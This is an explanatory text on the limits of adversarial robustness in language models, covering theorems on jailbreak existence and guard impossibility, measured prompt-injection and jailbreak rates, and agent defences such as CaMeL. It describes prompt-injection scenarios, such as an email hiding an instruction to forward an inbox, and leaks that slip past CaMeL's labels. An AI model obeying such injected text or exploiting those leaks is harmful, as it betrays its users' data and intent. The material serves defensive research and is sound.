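A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, and about as many possible prompts of 1,480 tokens as possible CIFAR-10 pictures. Testing every prompt is as hopeless as testing every picture, but the two input spaces have very different geometry.

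A pixel can get slightly brighter, but tokens are discrete, so the smallest possible edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every token and keep the meaning. Counting changed tokens therefore does not separate harmless edits from harmful ones, whereas a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel roughly does for images.

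Attacks on language models often have no limit, ε, on how much the attacker may change the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that image researchers needed this limit because the right answer depends on the picture, so replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. Developers of language models want certain outputs never to appear, whatever the prompt. The formula for adversarial risk then loses both its average over inputs and its ε, and measures only whether any prompt leads to a forbidden output. Researchers call such a prompt a jailbreak.

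Deciding whether an output is forbidden also takes judgement. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and experimenters usually use another language model to classify outputs. Rando and colleagues note that many of these automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score, so a test also has to measure whether the model is useful.

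These differences mean that several earlier results do not apply as stated:

| Earlier result | What it assumes | The difficulty with text |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric theorems for the sphere, the cube and Gaussian data | A continuous space and a limited ℓ2 change | Strings are separate points, and the attacker can write the whole prompt |
| Concentration for inputs with independent values | Distance is the share of values that differ | This allows discrete values, but the tokens in a sentence depend heavily on each other |
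| Universal law of robustness | A smooth function on continuous inputs that satisfy isoperimetry | Prompts do not form a continuous space |
| Certificates from Gaussian noise | Small random shifts to every value | A token plus a small shift is usually not a token |

The geometric theorems prove that errors exist close to the original input, which matters little when an attacker can write any prompt and doesn't need to stay close. The cryptographic hardness results carry over more easily because their inputs are already strings of bits, but nobody has shown that answering questions safely is one of the hard tasks.

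Attackers also find gradients less useful for text than for images. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and computes with those, so it has a gradient, but following the gradient usually leads to a point that matches no token. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as close to random search, and report that human experts often find the strongest attacks. A failed automated search is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for text than for images.

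### A component that a prompt can bring out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved an existence theorem that needs no distance between prompts. They treat the model as a probability distribution P over text and split it into two components:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is an undesired component with a small weight α, and P₊ is everything else. Each sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour. The theorem has two main conditions. First, after any prompt, the average score of the next sentence from P₋ must be at most some negative number γ. Second, text from P₋ must remain distinguishable from text from P₊, which means that each further sentence from P₋ must, on average, raise the log odds in favour of P₋ by more than β.

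A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. If a prompt is R times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, the odds of P₋ are multiplied by R. Over k sentences, the average of ln R exceeds βk, so at least one text of that length must have an R of at least e^(βk). After that text, the weight of the undesired component is at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · e^(−βk))

With β = 1 and α = 10^−3, seven sentences raise the undesired component's weight to 52%. With α = 10^−6, fourteen sentences raise it to 55%. So making the component a thousand times rarer only doubles the number of sentences needed to make it about as likely as everything else.

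To bring the model's average score below γ + ε, the theorem guarantees a prompt of length

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

measured in sentences. Only the first term depends on α, so the full length less than doubles. For ε = 0.1, it grows as follows:

| Weight α | Length for β = 1 | Length for β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 10.6 sentences | 2.1 sentences |
| 10^−6 | 17.5 sentences | 3.5 sentences |
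| 10^−12 | 31.3 sentences | 6.3 sentences |

Testing can't easily rule out such a small α. If a million samples from the unprompted model contain no trace of the component, the 3/N rule puts α below about 3 × 10^−6. With α at that limit, the theorem would still allow a prompt of about 16 sentences at β = 1.

Two common safeguards lengthen the guaranteed prompt but don't remove it. Fixed instructions placed before the user's text add an amount roughly proportional to their length. Generating n answers and keeping the best adds (ln n)/β, so choosing from 1,000 answers has the same effect on the bound as dividing α by 1,000.

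Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training a model to behave well may lower α, which lengthens the guarantee, but also raise β, which shortens it. They estimated that β was five times as large in a model trained on human feedback as in the same model before that training. If training cut α from 10^−3 to 10^−6 but raised β from 1 to 5, the guaranteed length would fall from 10.6 sentences to 3.5.

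### How strong is the mixture assumption?

Any distribution can be split in two, so the split itself assumes almost nothing. The conditions on P₋ are much stronger. For example, the theorem does not cover a model that produces a forbidden sentence once in a million times, whatever the prompt. The forbidden behaviour has a positive probability, but long runs of forbidden sentences are too rare to form a component with any fixed weight. The theorem covers models in which bad behaviour persists once it has started, as if the model had taken on a character.

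Some evidence suggests that real models are like this. Wolf and colleagues found that the internal representations of LLaMA models cluster according to whether the input shows good or bad behaviour, but they leave open whether the full distribution splits as the theorem requires. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, and one bad sentence falls far short of a long, competent harmful answer.

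The theorem proves that a prompt exists but does not give an outsider a way to find it. The proof relies on text from P₋, a component that nobody can extract from a real model. In experiments on Llama 2, text from a stand-in for this component changed the model's behaviour after roughly the predicted three sentences. These experiments concerned traits such as agreeableness, so they are weak evidence about the behaviour that developers work hardest to suppress.

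A prompt is discrete, but a language model's response to it is a set of probabilities, which is a point in a continuous space. *Mission Impossible* (2024) adapts the volume argument from image classifiers to this space and proves a similar result, that jailbreaks can exist even after safety training. The proof assumes, among other things, that the model's outputs are semantically meaningful.

### Rewriting prompts before the model reads them

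Instead of changing the model, a developer can put a program in front of it that rewrites dangerous prompts. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, a preprint from April, proved a limit on such programs. Let f(x) measure how far the model's response to prompt x departs from what the developer wants, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. The rewriting program D turns each prompt x into D(x). If the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece), f is continuous, and both safe prompts and prompts above the threshold exist, then D cannot have all three of these properties:

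- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every prompt strictly safe, with f(D(x)) < τ.

The proof is short:

1. D leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Because D is continuous, it must also leave unchanged any point that safe prompts approach as a limit.
2. The safe region is open, because f is continuous. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe region is neither of these, so it is not closed.
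3. Some point z outside the safe region is therefore a limit of safe prompts. Its score cannot be above τ, since scores below τ approach it, and it cannot be below τ, since z is not safe. So f(z) = τ.
4. D leaves z unchanged, so its score after rewriting is still τ, which is not strictly safe.

(The argument also needs the space to be Hausdorff, which means that any two points have separate neighbourhoods. All ordinary spaces do.)

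The basic theorem places only a weak limit on D, as a simple example shows. Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. Let D leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and send every other x to 1 − x. This D is continuous, and it makes every prompt strictly safe except x = 0.5, which stays exactly at the threshold. If the developer counts a score of 0.5 as safe, D has no failures. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is harmless when behaviour at the threshold is benign.

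They also prove that a whole region can stay above the threshold, but the proof requires the score near z to rise in some direction faster than the program can lower it. This condition never holds if the score can change just as fast along the path the program takes as in any other direction.

The larger problem is that the space of token sequences is not connected. Each string is an isolated point, so every rewriting rule is continuous in the mathematical sense. A rule that replaces every unsafe prompt with one fixed safe prompt then has all three properties. Bhatt and colleagues use a space of two separate points to show that the theorem requires connectedness. They apply the theorem to text by drawing a continuous function through the scores of a finite set of prompts. Such a function always exists, but the failure that the theorem guarantees may lie between the prompts, at a point that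 corresponds to no text.

The version of the result for finite sets does not require connectedness, but it proves less. It shows that if a program leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all others safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This follows almost immediately, because each unsafe prompt must become a safe prompt, which the program also leaves unchanged. The model then receives the same input for both prompts, so any record of attacks has to be made before the rewriting. The result does not imply that a harmful output gets through.

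A small experiment illustrates how discontinuous jumps could avoid the limit. Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 82 cells of a grid of prompt styles, and 66 were above the threshold. They then calculated the effect of a program that moves prompts to safer cells in discontinuous jumps. Moves of one grid step left 55 cells above the threshold, and moves of up to eight steps left none. The experiment did not include building a program that makes these moves while keeping the user's meaning, which is the hard part in practice.

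The theorem does not cover safety training, changes to the model's design, blocklists, checks on outputs, human review or systems that may refuse a prompt. Most deployed systems use at least one of these. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the mathematics, but it cannot check whether the assumptions describe a language model.

### Checking outputs

A developer who checks outputs doesn't have to anticipate every prompt. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite string, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine whether a string violates it.

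If an algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden, it can serve as a perfect guard. Conversely, suppose a perfect guard exists. To decide whether a string is forbidden, an algorithm can search through prompts and random seeds until the model produces that string, then run the guard on it. The search always ends because every string is a possible output. If the policy is undecidable, every guard must make infinitely many mistakes, because a list of exceptions could correct any finite number.

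Some natural policies are undecidable. Suppose a policy forbids any program that would delete a file when run. If we add a deletion to the end of an arbitrary program that deletes nothing, the new program violates the policy if and only if the original finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a program finishes.

A limit on output length removes this obstacle in principle. There are only finitely many strings of up to 1,000 tokens, so a list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect guard. But the list could have 10^5,000 entries, which is too many for a real system to store. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum error rate, because all of a guard's mistakes might be on strings that the model almost never produces. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning or effect of an output include a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and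 a given attacker.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no efficient external filter can reliably recognise harmful prompts. They concede that these models may behave in contrived ways. They also proved that in some settings no such filter can reliably recognise harmful outputs. The proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are problems that take a set amount of computation to solve.

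### Measured robustness in 2026

Published tests give error rates for particular attacks. A common test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes results in which attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor and 16.5% for the most robust model from another developer.

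A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate rose tenfold to about 2%, somewhat less than the roughly 3.0% expected if attempts were independent. A persistent attacker could try more than 15 times, and a stronger attack could also raise the rate, as with image classifiers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found one in every system they examined. But the time needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Safeguards can therefore become much more useful in practice even while jailbreaks still exist,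 as long as finding one takes more time than most attackers are willing to spend.

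## Which limits can system design avoid?

Most of the theorems so far assume that the system must answer every input and that the attacker can submit anything, as often as they like. A designer can change those conditions without making the learned part more robust. The system can decline to answer, cap the number of attempts, restrict what the learned part receives or passes on, or leave important decisions to ordinary code.

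### Declining to answer

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee for classifiers that may abstain. It has no perturbation budget. The attacker sees the trained classifier and can replace any number of test inputs with anything at all. In exchange, the guarantee assumes that the correct rule stays the same and belongs to a known class of VC dimension d. The learner has n labelled training examples, and it also sees the whole test set, n inputs without labels, before it answers any of them. It then works as follows:

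1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Look for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every training example, but disagrees with it on more than a chosen share e of the test set.
3. Refuse every input on which c and h disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the inputs that remain, and stop when no such c exists.

If h were still wrong on more than a share e of the test set at the end, the correct rule itself would be a suitable c, so the search could not have stopped. The method also never refuses a training example, so it rarely refuses ordinary new inputs, which come from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers and the share of ordinary inputs refused are each at most

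√( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For d = 10 and n = 50,000, the bound is about 8%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 4.6 million training examples and as many test inputs. Linear classifiers of CIFAR-10 pictures have d = 3,073, and with 50,000 examples the bound exceeds 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes, errors and refusals together must be at least of order √(d/n), so no method can do much better. If the best rule in the class is wrong 1% of the time, errors and refusals together must be at least about 10%, ignoring constants.

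The guarantee limits how often attacks succeed, but an attacker may need only one success. An error rate of 8% on 50,000 inputs allows about 4,000 wrong answers. The guarantee also doesn't usefully limit how many altered inputs the system refuses. An attacker who alters a third of the test set may cause the system to refuse that third, and someone must then handle those inputs another way.

The learner must see the whole set of test inputs. Otherwise, an attacker who finds a single input that it misclassifies can submit that input repeatedly and push the error rate toward 100%. With the whole set, the learner can detect the attack because the repeated inputs form a dense cluster. This requirement suits a system that works in batches, such as one that reviews the day's images overnight, better than a car that has to react to each image immediately.

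The method also needs a subroutine that finds the best classifier in the class for any labelled data, which can be infeasible. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) states that the problem is probably intractable for arbitrary training data, even for rules that output "yes" when all the bits in some set are on. Efficient algorithms exist for several simple classes when the training distribution is known, for example when the bits are independent coin tosses. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) extends such guarantees to test inputs that an adversary chooses, provided that the correct rule belongs to the class. None of these results guarantees correct answers on slightly altered pictures, and *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) states only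 that its algorithms may abstain on them.

### Why strong detectors deserve suspicion

Many published defences judge each picture alone and refuse those that look altered. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. Refusing altered pictures is therefore closely related to classifying them correctly.

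Suppose an attacker has moved a picture x by at most ε/2. If the detector gives the altered picture a label, the new classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that input. The search can always succeed because x is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε of x, where a robust detector never gives a wrong label.

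A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε, so allowing a system to refuse inputs about doubles the perturbation size it can withstand. The detector refuses every image on which the classifier is not robust. If built from the leading CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, it would be robust at 16/255 but would label at most about 74% of unaltered images correctly.

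For a neural network, the search is usually intractable, so a good detector does not provide a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that the implied classifier would still be a breakthrough, because nobody knows how to buy robustness with extra computation when an answer is due, and the shortage seems to be of data. That is a judgement about the state of the field and could turn out wrong, but it makes a useful check. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier well beyond the best one known. Some examples:

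| Data and norm | Detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy, counting refusals of altered pictures as correct | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |

The MNIST budget exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could swap one digit for another. Most of the 14 evaluations used fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke some of these defences. The factor of two fits well for certified defences, whose figures cannot be inflated by weak attacks. One certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at half that budget, 4/255.

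The reduction turns statistical limits on classifiers into limits on detectors at twice the budget. These limits include the trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues and the data requirement of Schmidt and colleagues. The reduction does not carry over the cryptographic hardness results, because it is slow. A signature check, for instance, detects any alteration with little computation and without recovering the original. The guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues also does not conflict with the reduction, since their method decides what to refuse after seeing the attack.

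### Limiting the number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 10^−4, this is about 1% for 100 attempts and 63% for 10,000. A cap of 100 attempts per account would stop 99% of attackers who have one account, without changing the model, but an attacker with 100 accounts could make 10,000 attempts and would have a 63% chance of success.

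An attacker who learns from failures does much better than one who guesses blindly. Suppose the weakness is a secret four-digit code, so a blind guess works with probability 10^−4. If the response reveals whether a guess was too high or too low, 14 guesses are always enough, because each one halves the remaining range. A classifier's scores give similar feedback. Hiding them helps, but the attacker may still be able to test attacks on a substitute model, where the cap on attempts doesn't apply, and try only the ones that work there on the real system.

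Success also breaks the calculation. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an attacker can repeat any error they find, and can presumably share it as well. The next person's first attempt then succeeds with a probability near 1, so a cap is worth little unless the developer notices the first success and repairs the weakness quickly. (Attempts can also do worse than independence predicts, as they did against Claude Opus 5. One possible reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others.)

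A cap on suspicious requests can also restrict honest users. If the system wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, a heavy user reaches a cap of 100 after about 10,000 requests.

### A narrower interface

Exact verification worked for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks largely because they have only five inputs. Few tasks can be described with five numbers, but a designer can often restrict what the learned part passes to the rest of the system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. The guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

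In the simplest pattern, the model only selects an action from a fixed list. A customer-service agent might be able to send customers a link to their last order, direct them to their password settings, or direct them to their payment settings. The results of these actions never return to the model. An attacker may find any number of prompts that make the model choose the wrong action, but the developer has only three possible outcomes to check.

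In another pattern, a model reads each file separately and answers only whether it is an invoice, and a later step emails the files marked as invoices to the accounts department. An attacker can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could do the same by writing a fake invoice. The malicious file cannot change the answer for any other file, so an attacker who controls 3 of 1,000 files can change at most 3 answers.

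These agents can do only what their designers foresaw. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees.

### CaMeL: taking decisions away from untrusted text

CaMeL allows more varied tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

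1. A first language model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a second language model. This model reads the email but has no tools, and it must return a value in the form of an email address.
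4. The interpreter labels every value with its source. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted, and so does anything computed from it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Here it sends the reminder only if the address is on a trusted list or the user approves it.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the instruction cannot add that step because the program already exists. It may cause the second model to return the attacker's address, but the policy then blocks the reminder. Willison's earlier design had the two models but no labels, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker.

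Wolf and colleagues' theorem that some prompt brings out a model's undesired component may still be true of both models, but it matters much less here because the attacker does not write the first model's prompt and the second model cannot act. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls such defences deterministic, in contrast to filters and special training, which only make a successful injection less likely.

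The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data goes, but not whether the content is true. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent sends today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change what the message says, but not who receives it. There is also no protection if the user pastes an attacker's text into the request itself.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that users who must approve too many actions will start to approve everything. The checks can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's utility on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection.

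Garby and colleagues also note that CaMeL has no proof that its labels catch every leak, and they describe two that the labels miss. In a simplified version of the first, a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable doesn't change, so CaMeL leaves it marked as public. If a later step sends an email only when the variable is "yes", the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high. The second leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter that runs a program again after a failure. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, so 20 runs could reveal a number up to a million. An outsider cannot directly insert code that exploits these leaks, because the first model never reads untrusted text.

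The LLMbda system labels every value at every step. A proof checked in Lean shows that secrets cannot influence public outputs, except for whether the program finishes. On the banking tasks, an agent built with LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

Requiring that untrusted text have no influence on an agent would make most agents useless, since people want them to act on what they read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the imaginary one lacks. An agent meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as it first reads untrusted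 text. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The rule hinders any task in which the agent must read before it acts.

Agents that store data between requests raise a further problem, because text saved during one request can cause harm in a later one. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by keeping the labels attached to saved data and completing each plan before any tool runs. All these systems work around the way a language model mixes instructions and data in one stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating the two as an open problem and includes how to define that separation precisely among its research questions.

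### What a developer can promise

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The high-risk category includes uses in healthcare, infrastructure, law enforcement, education and employment. These systems must also be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

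Bastounis and colleagues quote a 2023 draft of the resilience duty and argue that general reliability rules without numbers must acknowledge the inevitability results. The duty does not specify a perturbation budget, a tolerated rate of successful attacks or a limit on the attacker's effort. If it required that no attack ever succeed, and the theorems held for the system in question, nobody could comply.

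A duty to make a system resilient to an appropriate level does not require perfection. Similarly, a bank must have a suitable vault, but a successful robbery does not by itself prove that the vault was unsuitable. The geometric theorems also rest on assumptions that photographs probably do not meet, so they do not show that the duty is impossible to fulfill for image classifiers. However, developers still have no way to know in advance which level of resilience is appropriate.

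Developers could make a more useful commitment by specifying the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the tolerated success rate. For example, a developer might promise that an attacker with 100 attempts and no access to the weights will succeed at most 1% of the time. If 300 independent attack campaigns of that size all failed, the 3/N rule would support the promise with 95% confidence, though only for attackers as skilled as those in the test.

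A developer can guarantee more when ordinary code makes the final decision. For example, an agent's designer could guarantee that no text in an incoming email can cause a payment to an account the user has not approved. This guarantee holds even if an attacker completely fools the model that reads the email, provided that the interpreter and the policy are correct and the user reads what they approve.
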